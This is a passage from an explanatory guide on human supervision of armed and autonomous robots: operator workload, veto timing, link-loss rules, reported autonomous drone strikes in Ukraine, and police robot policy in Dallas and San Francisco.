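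Several critics think doctrine is the weak point. David Petraeus, a retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan describe autonomy as a "command-design problem" that needs new doctrine and organisations, not just more drones, according to Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* also calls for including target-selection software in doctrine, tactics and training. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a paper from INSS at the National Defense University, adds that the doctrine must include "enforceable human authority". This requirement is the most useful for a course because an instructor can test whether a commander's order stops the machine.

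Tucker (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the new command isn't starting from scratch, and the *Vincennes* and Patriot inquiries already contain much of what a first course would need. There is little time to write that course. The command's deadline is 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028, and National Law Review reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by that fiscal year.

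## Supervising robots during a mission

During a shift, the weapon can go unsupervised if the depot's operator has too many robots to watch, too few seconds before a shot or no radio link.

### How many robots can one person handle?

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a simple way to estimate this. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. While one robot works alone, he can attend to others:

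```
robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1
```

If a patrol robot can walk for 60 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 15 seconds, one operator can supervise 60/15 + 1 = 5 such robots. The operator helps the other four while the first one walks, then returns to the first just as it needs help again.

Each time the operator switches to a robot, he also has to work out where it is and what it was doing. If that takes 5 seconds, each interaction lasts 20 seconds and the number of robots he can supervise falls to 60/20 + 1 = 4.

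Four robots is still an upper limit. Each robot takes up 20 of every 80 seconds of the operator's time, so four leave him no time to look at the fixed camera or answer the guard commander. With the depot's three robots, he has a quarter of his time left for everything else.

The formula also uses averages and assumes that robots need help one after another. If intruders cut the fence in three places and all three robots raise an alert at once, the third waits 40 seconds. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds, through mathematical analysis and simulation, that variation in the two times and the order in which the operator helps the robots can change the maximum team size, but never to below the formula's answer.

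In practice, an operator may manage fewer robots. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the operator has to remember the state of every robot, and that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows. Neglect time also gets shorter in more complicated surroundings, and an operator who distrusts a robot will step in sooner than necessary. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) notes that the attention each vehicle's tasks require, as well as the number of vehicles, will probably limit an operator.

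For an armed robot, the bigger problem is that neglect time is defined by performance. Performance might mean speed towards a goal, and a robot could score well on that while aiming its gun at the wrong person. Staff should instead ask how long they can ignore the weapon before it could cause irreversible harm. For a gun that can fire by itself, that may be a few seconds.

### A hundred robots and one commander

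In the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, one commander at a time ran a much larger number of robots, a swarm of about 100 of different kinds, and completed the missions. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the programme's exercises at US Army urban training sites.

The commanders could do this because they didn't steer the robots. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, a commander selected a "play" and made minor adjustments to it, much as a quarterback does in American football. When a hundred robots are carrying out four plays, the commander has four things to attend to, so the formula might still work if it counted plays instead of robots.

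A commander may also have a team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one OFFSET team divided the work among a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set the objectives and changed the plan, but did not directly command the swarm. An army that planned for one person per hundred robots based on these trials could therefore badly underestimate how many people it needed.

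Every ten minutes, the commanders in the Oregon State study reported their workload, stress and fatigue. In the final exercise, researchers also estimated workload from five components. Adams explained in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the estimate often crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time. Such brief overload may do little harm while a swarm is mapping a street, but it could matter when a commander has to decide whether to fire. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and making that decision. Completing a mission doesn't show that a commander could have noticed one robot about to attack the wrong person.

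Older experiments with ground robots were less encouraging. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that workload rose with the number of robots, which often reduced overall performance. She noted that aircraft often meet fewer barriers than ground vehicles, which have to deal with kerbs and other obstacles. The depot's robots walk, so the older results may be a better guide to how often they will need help.

A fixed number of robots per operator also doesn't account for changes in that number during a shift. At the depot, an operator who has watched one robot for hours may suddenly have to watch three. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) addresses the newer question of how such changes affect workload.

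### Is there time for a veto?

A person has a real veto only if he can see the problem, understand it and stop the weapon before it fires. The US directive calls for human judgment but doesn't set a minimum time for this, so the staff have to work it out for each weapon.

Suppose three drones approach the depot together. The radar detects them 1,000 metres away, closing at 50 metres a second, so they will arrive in 20 seconds. The operator needs 6 seconds to check each alarm.

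| Time since detection | Distance of the drones | What the operator has done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1,000 metres | Nothing yet |
| 6 seconds | 700 metres | Checked the first alarm |
| 12 seconds | 400 metres | Checked the second |
| 18 seconds | 100 metres | Checked the third |
| 20 seconds | 0 metres | The drones arrive |

The operator finishes with two seconds to spare only if the equipment takes no time. If the software takes 2 seconds to label a drone, and the gun must fire at least 4 seconds before the drone arrives so that the wreckage falls short of the stores, he has 14 seconds, which is enough for two alarms. If he must approve each shot, the third drone gets through.

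If the gun fires unless the operator stops it, he can veto a shot only during the gun's wait after the alarm. With a 3-second wait, the gun will fire before he has finished checking even the first drone, while that drone is still 850 metres away. A 10-second wait gives him time to veto the first shot, but not the second or third if all three alarms sounded together. The staff could make the gun engage one drone at a time and restart the wait for each, but the drones would arrive before three 10-second waits were over.

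Detecting the drones at 2,000 metres would double the time to 40 seconds. The screen could also show the three drones as a single group, so that the operator makes one decision. But he might then approve firing on a farmer's crop-spraying drone flying near two attackers. If neither change gives the operator enough time, the guard commander shouldn't count on his veto. She has to make the decision beforehand and close the road while the gun is allowed to fire by itself.

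Staff can run a trial to test whether an operator can veto a shot in time. They load the robot's gun with blanks, stage a false alarm, tell the operator to stop the gun if he thinks the alarm is wrong, and record whether the gun stops before it fires. They should repeat the trial with several alarms at once, because an operator who succeeds with one may fail with three.

### Quiet watches and repeated prompts

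On most nights nobody attacks the depot, and people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, often within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. An operator who is still looking at the screen may react more slowly or miss a person altogether. He also comes to expect an empty fence, so he needs stronger evidence before he treats a shape in the grass as an intruder. If only one armed intruder comes each year, he will probably never find out how much worse he gets at spotting intruders after midnight.

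Shorter watches help operators stay alert. If two operators swap every half hour, neither has to watch the screen all night, but the depot needs two qualified people on each shift. The incoming operator also needs a minute to learn what the other has been watching, and someone must keep watching the fence during that time. Regular tasks, such as describing each robot's surroundings over the radio every ten minutes, may also help.

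The guard commander can also send colleagues to the fence as staged intruders during a real shift, but armed guards must cover the fence while the gun is disconnected. If most intruders are colleagues, the operator may assume that a real attacker is a colleague too.

Too many prompts also encourage operators to approve requests without reading them. Suppose the robots ask for approval 200 times in a shift, mostly to walk around parked trucks, and only one request is wrong. An operator who presses "yes" every time will be right 199 times. This saves him time and rarely causes harm, so he has little reason to stop. It differs from automation bias because he may have no opinion about the robots' accuracy and may be pressing the button just to clear the screen.

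Operators would probably come to dismiss "possible weapon" alarms out of habit, since the label is nearly always false at this fence. An operator who has dismissed five a day for months may also dismiss a real one.

The best remedy is to remove prompts that don't need a person's judgement. The remaining ones should require the operator to look at the scene. For example, he might have to enter how many people he sees and which way they are walking, rather than just choose "yes" or "no". If he doesn't answer, the request to use force should expire. If silence counted as approval, it would be impossible to tell whether he had considered the request carefully or was asleep.

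### What should a robot do when the link fails?

When the radio link fails, an operator may lose the video feed, the controls or both. Staff have to decide before the mission how the robot will respond, since they can't send a new order once the link is down.

| Response | Where it can work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A ground robot inside the fence | An enemy can halt every robot with a jammer, or capture one. A flying drone can hover only until its battery runs out |
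| Return | A drone or vehicle with a safe route home | It needs an accurate position, which jamming may also disrupt, and an enemy can follow it to its base |
| Continue without authority to fire | A supply run or an unarmed patrol | It acts on old orders and may drive into roadworks or follow somebody onto the public road |
| Continue with authority to fire | At most, a small area without civilians and for a short time | Nobody can call off an attack if a civilian arrives or a soldier surrenders |

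The robot's legs, camera and weapon can respond differently. If the depot armed a patrol robot, the robot could continue its route and keep recording pictures while its gun locked automatically.

The concrete storage buildings block the signal for a few seconds on every patrol, and a robot that turned back each time would never finish its route. The staff might lock any gun after one second without a signal, but let the robot keep walking for two minutes before it turns back. When the link returns, the gun should stay locked until the operator has seen a fresh picture and given a new order. Otherwise the robot could act on an approval given before the break and shoot somebody who has since dropped his rifle.

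A Ukrainian test is an extreme case of drones continuing with authority to fire. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian forces switched drones to a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, and the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, as saying that "everything it sees will be killed" and that there was no connection to the drone and no video.

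The claim emerged two years after the event, and Small Wars Journal treats it as unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the drones had no link in that mode, so the lack of a link was not an accident.

### Jamming and onboard targeting in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and both have made their drones more autonomous. At first, software mainly took over the last part of the flight. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently the two sides used machine vision at scale only to lock onto a target that an operator had already chosen. The drone could then hit the target even if jamming cut the link in the final seconds.

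Jamming of satellite navigation led developers to automate more of the drone's work. Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing live camera pictures with stored photographs of the ground. Ukrainian intelligence believes this is probably meant to reduce its dependence on satellite signals, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone that can find its own way to an area needs a pilot only to choose the target, and object-recognition software can do that too.

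Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, found signs of that last change in a Molniya, a Russian attack drone. He reported that it had a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He had previously seen this only in the V2U, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He warned people that a drone detector would no longer save them. Detectors that rely on radio signals can't pick up a drone that doesn't transmit.

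*AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported on 3 July that Russia had begun using the autonomous Molniya drone on a large scale in the Zaporizhzhia region. Beskrestnov, however, describes autonomous target selection as in the early stages of combat testing on both sides. Both could be right, since Russia may be testing the software by launching many drones at a real city.

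Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that Ukrainian forces were also testing weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. The targets were fuel storage sites and military equipment, and he said the tests had not killed civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. There appears to be no independent check of that claim.

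Each of these steps takes a decision away from the supervisor. If a drone locks onto a truck at the last moment, its pilot has already seen the truck. If the drone has no link, the pilot makes his last decision at launch, when he may know only the area and the kind of target.

### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The regional administration initially reported two deaths and nine people wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

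In August, The New York Times published an investigation of the strike, based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and others. They concluded that operators had sent the drone towards that petrol station, and that its software had then selected the exact target, probably propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around the building and never reached its target.

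According to Meduza, the drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two largely intact drones that had failed to explode. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is made by the American company Nvidia. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the hardware. It denied selling the computers in Russia but acknowledged that resellers make them widely available.

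The investigators could also read the data on a computer because it was unencrypted. They reported finding pictures of the terrain and code that identified the kinds of object the software was trained to recognise and attack. Some of the evidence is stronger than the rest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna and no radio signals | Nobody was steering the drones | Whether the software chose a target or followed a fixed route |
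| A camera and an Nvidia computer | The drones could analyse pictures on board | Whether they did so to navigate, to select targets or both |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drones could find their way without satellite signals | How they selected a target |
| Code for recognising objects, including propane tanks | The software could select targets of those kinds | Whether it had selected a tank before this drone crashed |

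Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes the missing antenna, but a drone flying a programmed route could also lack one. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and the public has to rely on the investigators' description of it. The computer alone proves little, because students and start-ups buy the same model for ordinary projects. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence also found one in a Russian S-71M cruise missile.

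The published accounts do not establish that the drone that killed people had the same equipment as the drones that reporters saw. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the New York Times article. Its account suggests that the two intact drones came from the same attack, while Rzeczpospolita places them in earlier ones. The fatal drone probably had the same equipment, since it flew in a group of similar drones without transmitting, but this is an inference. The investigators also work for one side in the war, and Russia appears to have given no public account of how the drone worked.

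Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Rzeczpospolita reports that she added a condition: the findings must be confirmed. Semafor titled its report *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), although people had apparently chosen the petrol station as the target.

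That choice affects how to classify the weapon under the US directive. If the Russian operators knew about the tanks at this station and meant to hit one of them, they had arguably selected a specific target group, and the drone might count as semi-autonomous. If they sent it there to attack whatever it recognised, it was autonomous. The available evidence doesn't show which happened.

The cause of the deaths is uncertain too. If the drone was heading for a tank and hit a wall, its navigation failed, though the software may have identified the tank correctly. A pilot with a live picture might have steered around the wall or seen the people and turned away. The pilot might also have continued, because the people who launched the drone had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and better target recognition would not have corrected that decision.

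### Signs that supervision has become nominal

An operator can remain at the screen long after he has stopped influencing what the weapon does. The guard commander should check the logs for this each week instead of waiting for an incident.

The reviewer starts with approval times. If checking a second camera takes at least 4 seconds and the operator approves most requests in 1 second, he isn't checking it for most requests. An average can hide this because one long delay can offset many instant approvals, so the reviewer needs to count the approvals made in under 4 seconds. Approvals made while the picture was frozen or the link was down are stronger evidence, since the operator couldn't have seen what he was approving.

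Next she compares the operator's veto rate with the error rate from the trials. Suppose about 5% of the robots' requests should be refused. An operator who catches every error would then veto about five requests in every 100, and would veto none in only about one set of 100 out of 170 (0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.6%). If he vetoes none, she therefore has reason to test him with requests she knows are wrong. A high veto rate also needs investigation, because the software may have got worse or he may be refusing everything to avoid blame.

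Overrides that operators don't log are harder to find, so the gun should keep its own count of shots and self-defence overrides. The commander compares those counts with the operators' written reports and the ammunition left in the magazine. If the gun has counted six overrides and the operators reported only two, somebody has been bypassing the ten-second lock without explaining why. If the login records show one operator approving requests for 14 hours without a break, he has probably left his login open for his colleagues, and nobody can tell who was supervising the gun.

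## Police, border and guard robots

Suppose the war ends and a transport company buys the depot. Its security firm keeps the three patrol robots and the gun on the mast. The fence, the road and the camera software haven't changed, but the guards are now allowed to use much less force. In peacetime there are no enemy soldiers, and most people who climb the fence are at worst thieves.

### When police may kill

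Outside armed conflict, police may kill intentionally only to protect life from an immediate threat, and only when nothing less will work. Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, compared the laws of 146 states with this standard and found that many fell short, according to a statement republished by Unwanted Witness. A police service can't assume that its national law meets the standard. The same standard generally applies to soldiers who guard a base in peacetime.

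An army may attack enemy fighters because they belong to the enemy's forces. The Geneva Academy's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* argues that this leaves some scope for autonomous weapons in war. Police, however, may not target anyone for belonging to a group. Even if software could recognise escaped prisoners perfectly, that would not justify shooting one who was walking away unarmed.

In a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly, Heyns wrote that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider the facts of each case, including the person's intent. He added that unmanned systems generally can't capture anyone, and questioned whether police could lawfully use armed ones at all. Amnesty International (2024) points out that the UN's principles for police treat persuasion and negotiation as central ways to avoid force. A person still has to do the negotiating, though a robot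 can relay their voice.

Police officers who shoot someone often say they feared for their own lives. Someone operating an armed robot from a locked guardroom can rarely claim this, and the robot has no life to defend. The operator could lawfully fire only to protect other people, such as a guard at the fence. Even then, the operator would have to consider whether the robot could shield the guard, distract the attacker or give everyone time to leave.

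Using a less lethal weapon doesn't solve the problem. Heyns notes that almost any force can kill or seriously injure in some circumstances, and that police must use the minimum force each case requires. He describes a German company's system that automatically releases tear gas if someone ignores a warning and moves further into a restricted area. At the depot, this system would gas a deaf man who was looking for a telephone and threatened nobody.

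The security firm removes the gun. Using it would rarely be lawful, and the firm can call the police if somebody starts shooting.

### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot dead five police officers at a protest march in Dallas. He also wounded nine officers and two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Police cornered him in a college building. After a 45-minute gun battle and two hours of negotiation, Police Chief David Brown told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without endangering another officer.

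CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016) reports that the team improvised a plan in 15 to 20 minutes and that Brown approved it. Officers drove a robot carrying explosives to within a few feet of Johnson, behind a corner, and detonated the explosives. Police in the United States had never killed anyone this way.

People controlled the robot remotely and made every decision, and Brown took responsibility for the main one. The Dallas Observer reported that he told CNN the talks had failed and that trying to move a sniper into position would have exposed more officers. According to The Washington Times (2016), he believed that Johnson was determined to hurt more officers and said he would make the same decision again.

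There is a strong case that Johnson was still an immediate threat, because he was armed and had already killed five people. It is harder to judge whether the police had an alternative. Johnson was cornered, so they might have been able to wait. A robot that could carry a bomb to within a few feet of him might also have carried tear gas or a camera. These might have failed, and Johnson might have shot the robot, but trying them would have been worth the risk of losing a robot. Heyns argues that better technology brings heavier obligations in deciding whether to use force and how much. On that view, police who have a robot must consider the safer options it gives them as well as the attack it makes possible.

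The review was slow and mostly closed to the public. Prosecutors presented the case to a grand jury, as they must after every police shooting, and it declined to bring charges in 2018. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that police had refused requests for the autopsies, ballistic reports and transcripts of the negotiations, citing the ongoing investigation. Brown later wrote about his decision in his autobiography but deliberately did not consult the investigation file. A grand jury decides whether to bring criminal charges, so its decision doesn't establish that the plan was the safest one available. The transcripts and a minute-by-minute account of the last half hour would be better evidence on that question.

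### San Francisco, 2022

San Francisco's police owned a Remotec F5A, the same model as the robot in Dallas. A 2021 California law, AB 481, required the department to have the city's elected Board of Supervisors approve a policy for it. The department's first draft did not mention lethal force by robots. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee that examined the draft, added the sentence "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person", according to Mission Local's *Killer robots to be permitted under SFPD draft policy* (2022).

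The police crossed this out and substituted wording that allowed robots to use deadly force when the risk to life was imminent and would "outweigh any other force option available to SFPD". Peskin accepted the change because the department had persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only option. But officers could not have applied this wording as a test, because a risk can't outweigh a force option.

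On 29 November the supervisors replaced it with a clearer text. Officers would first have to try other kinds of force or de-escalation, but could skip these if they concluded that they would not work. Only the chief or one of two other senior officers could authorise a robot to use deadly force. Sources differ on whose life had to be at risk. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) mentions only members of the public, while The Robot Report quotes a version that also covers officers.

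The ordinance records how the supervisors voted:

| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November | Approve the policy, with lethal force allowed, on first reading | 8–3 |
| 6 December | Replace the permission with a ban | 8–3 |
| 6 December | Approve the amended policy on first reading | 11–0 |
| 13 December | Pass the amended policy | 10–1 |

Five supervisors who had approved the policy in November voted for the ban a week later. Because the November vote was only a first reading, the permission never took effect.

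Supporters mainly cited rare emergencies. The police chief, William Scott, argued that mass violence was becoming more common and the city needed a last resort. The San Francisco Police Department said in its *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had no plans to put firearms on robots. In extreme cases, a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building and disorient or incapacitate an armed person inside.

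Opponents had several objections. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee told Mission Local that hurting somebody through a video screen is very different from hurting somebody in front of you. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that a robot's limited view makes force against the wrong person more likely. Supervisor Dean Preston wanted the city to work on reducing police force instead of giving officers "new tools to kill people", according to IoT World Today's *San Francisco Reverses Killer Robot Ruling*. Police Magazine (2022) reported that Supervisor Gordon Mar, who had voted for the policy, grew uncomfortable with the precedent it would set for other cities. Some supervisors also felt that the public had too little time to discuss the policy.

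The objection about the robot's view is the most useful for writing a policy, because police can test it. They could compare how often operators using the robot's camera and officers in the room mistake a hostage for a gunman. The supporters' argument is harder to test because cases like Dallas are rare.

San Francisco's supervisors barred police robots from using deadly force and sent the question back to a committee, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). The ban was still in place in 2026. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* states that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." It also requires operators to complete a six-week FBI course and log every use.

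This ban is narrower than Peskin's original sentence, which covered all force against people. The police may still use robots to arrest suspects, and the policy doesn't specify whether a robot may carry a charge that is meant to stun but could kill. In its 2022 statement, the department classed such a charge as an "intermediate" force option unless it caused serious injury or death. An officer could therefore believe he was obeying the ban until the charge killed someone.

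Police can also repurpose equipment they already have. Their robots can carry a device that disables bombs with a jet of water fired by a blank shotgun shell. Police in nearby Oakland acknowledged that they could load the device with live rounds in an emergency, though they later dropped their own proposal to let robots kill. AB 481 requires police to get approval before using existing equipment for a new purpose. A plan like the one in Dallas would probably have needed the supervisors' approval in advance, which officers could not have got in 20 minutes.

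### The SGR-A1 on the Korean border

Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun, for the demilitarised zone between South and North Korea. Its heat and motion detectors pick up people and alert a command centre, according to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*. The system classifies anyone who enters the zone as an enemy by default, then tries to identify the person using voice recognition and an access code.

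Some reports said the gun could then fire by itself in an autonomous mode. Samsung denied this, telling Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 a company spokesman repeated that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically at what they detected. Lawfare concludes that outsiders can't be sure, and argues that neither the company nor South Korea could admit to an autonomous mode if there were one. If so, the denials are weak evidence, because the company would have issued them either way.

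The reports may also have described different things. A sentry gun can detect and challenge people automatically while a soldier controls the trigger. The same hardware might be able to fire without a soldier if somebody changed its settings, as with the Altius drone. Inspectors would need to see the settings and firing logs to settle the question.

Presuming that everyone is an enemy is troubling even if a soldier always fires the gun. The two Koreas never signed a peace treaty, so South Korea can argue that the Demilitarized Zone is a military front. But people also cross it to escape from the North, and a refugee doesn't know the access code. His failure to give it probably means he is a stranger, but it is poor evidence that he is hostile. The soldier at the command centre may already think of him as an enemy because the system has labelled him one.

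At an ordinary border, shooting someone on the presumption would be unlawful, because crossing without permission does not threaten anyone's life. A sentry robot there may detect people, speak to them in several languages and call a patrol, which can then arrest them or give them water.

### Patrol robots and police drones

Even an unarmed robot can send armed people to the wrong place. At the depot, the camera software produces about 1,800 false "possible weapon" labels a year. If the security firm connected the software directly to the police, officers would arrive about five times a day expecting a gunman. If an operator checked each picture first and dismissed 99 in 100 false labels, officers would come unnecessarily about 18 times a year.

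That is still often enough to hurt somebody. The operator should therefore tell the police what he sees, such as "a man with a long metal object, changing a tyre", and leave out the software's label. If he cancels a call, the message has to reach the officers directly, which didn't happen at the school in Baltimore County.

San Francisco publishes figures on how its police use such machines. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists the following:

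| | Ground robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Number owned | 17 | 98 |
| Use in 2025 | 7 operations with small throwable robots; the others only in training | About 1,122 deployments from January to August |
| Annual cost | $1,445 for maintenance | About $5.3 million, from a donation |
| Complaints | None | None |
| Violations found by internal audits | None | None |

The ground robots looked for suspects during searches and other dangerous operations, and nobody was injured. Robots have the clearest advantage in this kind of work, because an officer who goes round a corner first may have to decide at once whether to shoot.

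The drone figures are less informative because they combine patrols, investigations and training, and don't show how often a drone found what officers were looking for or sent them to an innocent person. The count of deployments also leaves out the last four months of the year. The absence of complaints is weak evidence about privacy, because people can't complain about a drone they never noticed.

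All these results come from the department itself. An independent evaluator would take a random sample of flights, compare what the operator reported with what officers found, and record whether anyone used force. The evaluator would also compare response times and injuries with those on similar calls when no drone was available. A drone might get a picture to officers two minutes sooner, but the evaluation should measure whether this leads to fewer injuries or only to more stops.

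Residents' trust in a robot is separate from its operators' trust in it. People may accept a robot that looks for a missing child but resent the same robot at a demonstration. Heyns warned that using unmanned systems against striking miners, even with less lethal weapons, could look like treating the miners as less than human. Human Rights Watch considers autonomous weapons incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly. An unarmed drone doesn't threaten marchers in the same way, but some people may stay home if they think the police are recording their faces.

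If 500 people a day pass the depot and the firm keeps its video for 30 days, it holds 15,000 sightings of people, most of whom were just using the road. Deleting video after three days unless somebody reports an incident would cut this to 1,500. The firm could also have the software blur everything beyond the fence, but it would then lose pictures of a man loading stolen goods into a van there.

### Additions to the military procedure

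Like an army, a police or guard service has to limit, test and supervise its robots and train its operators. It also has to make four decisions that the depot's wartime staff could largely leave to their chain of command.

| Addition | What the service decides | How it goes wrong | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-of-force policy | What each robot may do to a person, including with gas, shocks and stun charges | The policy bans only "deadly" force | Injuries from devices that nobody classed as deadly |
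| Public approval | Which uses elected officials accept before officers need them | Officers improvise a new use in an emergency | The log contains a use that isn't on the approved list |
| Bystander safety | Who must be out of the area, and who checks | The robot's camera can't see behind a door | Officers find people in rooms they thought were empty |
| Named decision-maker | Who may authorise force, and who replaces that person | The choice drifts to whoever holds the controller | Somebody adds the name to the log afterwards |

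The use-of-force policy takes the place of the depot's rules of engagement, and the service should publish it. It should cover every kind of force, as Peskin's first sentence did, and then list any exceptions. Heyns also recommended that an independent panel, free of commercial and police interests, test each weapon together with its sights and guidelines in realistic conditions, such as darkness.

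**Public approval** works only if somebody reads what the police submit. Under AB 481, San Francisco's supervisors must find that there is no reasonable alternative to the equipment, and must review its use every year. The police department held two public meetings on its 2025 report, and the supervisors approved the report by 11 votes to 0 on 30 June 2026, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026). But the department wrote in the report that officers did not use submachine guns in 2024. The year is wrong, which suggests that somebody copied the line from an older report.

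The law lists *remotely piloted* vehicles, so a robot that patrols by itself might not be covered unless officials add it. The law also applies only to law enforcement agencies, not to the depot's private security firm. The firm could still publish its rules and invite people who use the road to comment on them.

Bystanders need more protection in police operations than in war, because police have no military advantage to weigh against a neighbour's life. Before any robot uses force, officers should clear bystanders from the area or use something other than the robot's camera to confirm that none are there. If they can do neither, an explosive is almost never acceptable, because its blast may go through a wall.

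The named decision-maker should be senior enough to refuse, and close enough to the incident to see the robot's video and talk to the negotiator. San Francisco's rejected text named three officers, which would have made responsibility clear but could have caused delay if none of them answered the phone. At the depot, the shift supervisor decides whether a robot may follow someone or sound its siren, and the police make all decisions about force. If the supervisor can't reach the police, the robot keeps its distance and continues filming, and the guards move away from the fence.
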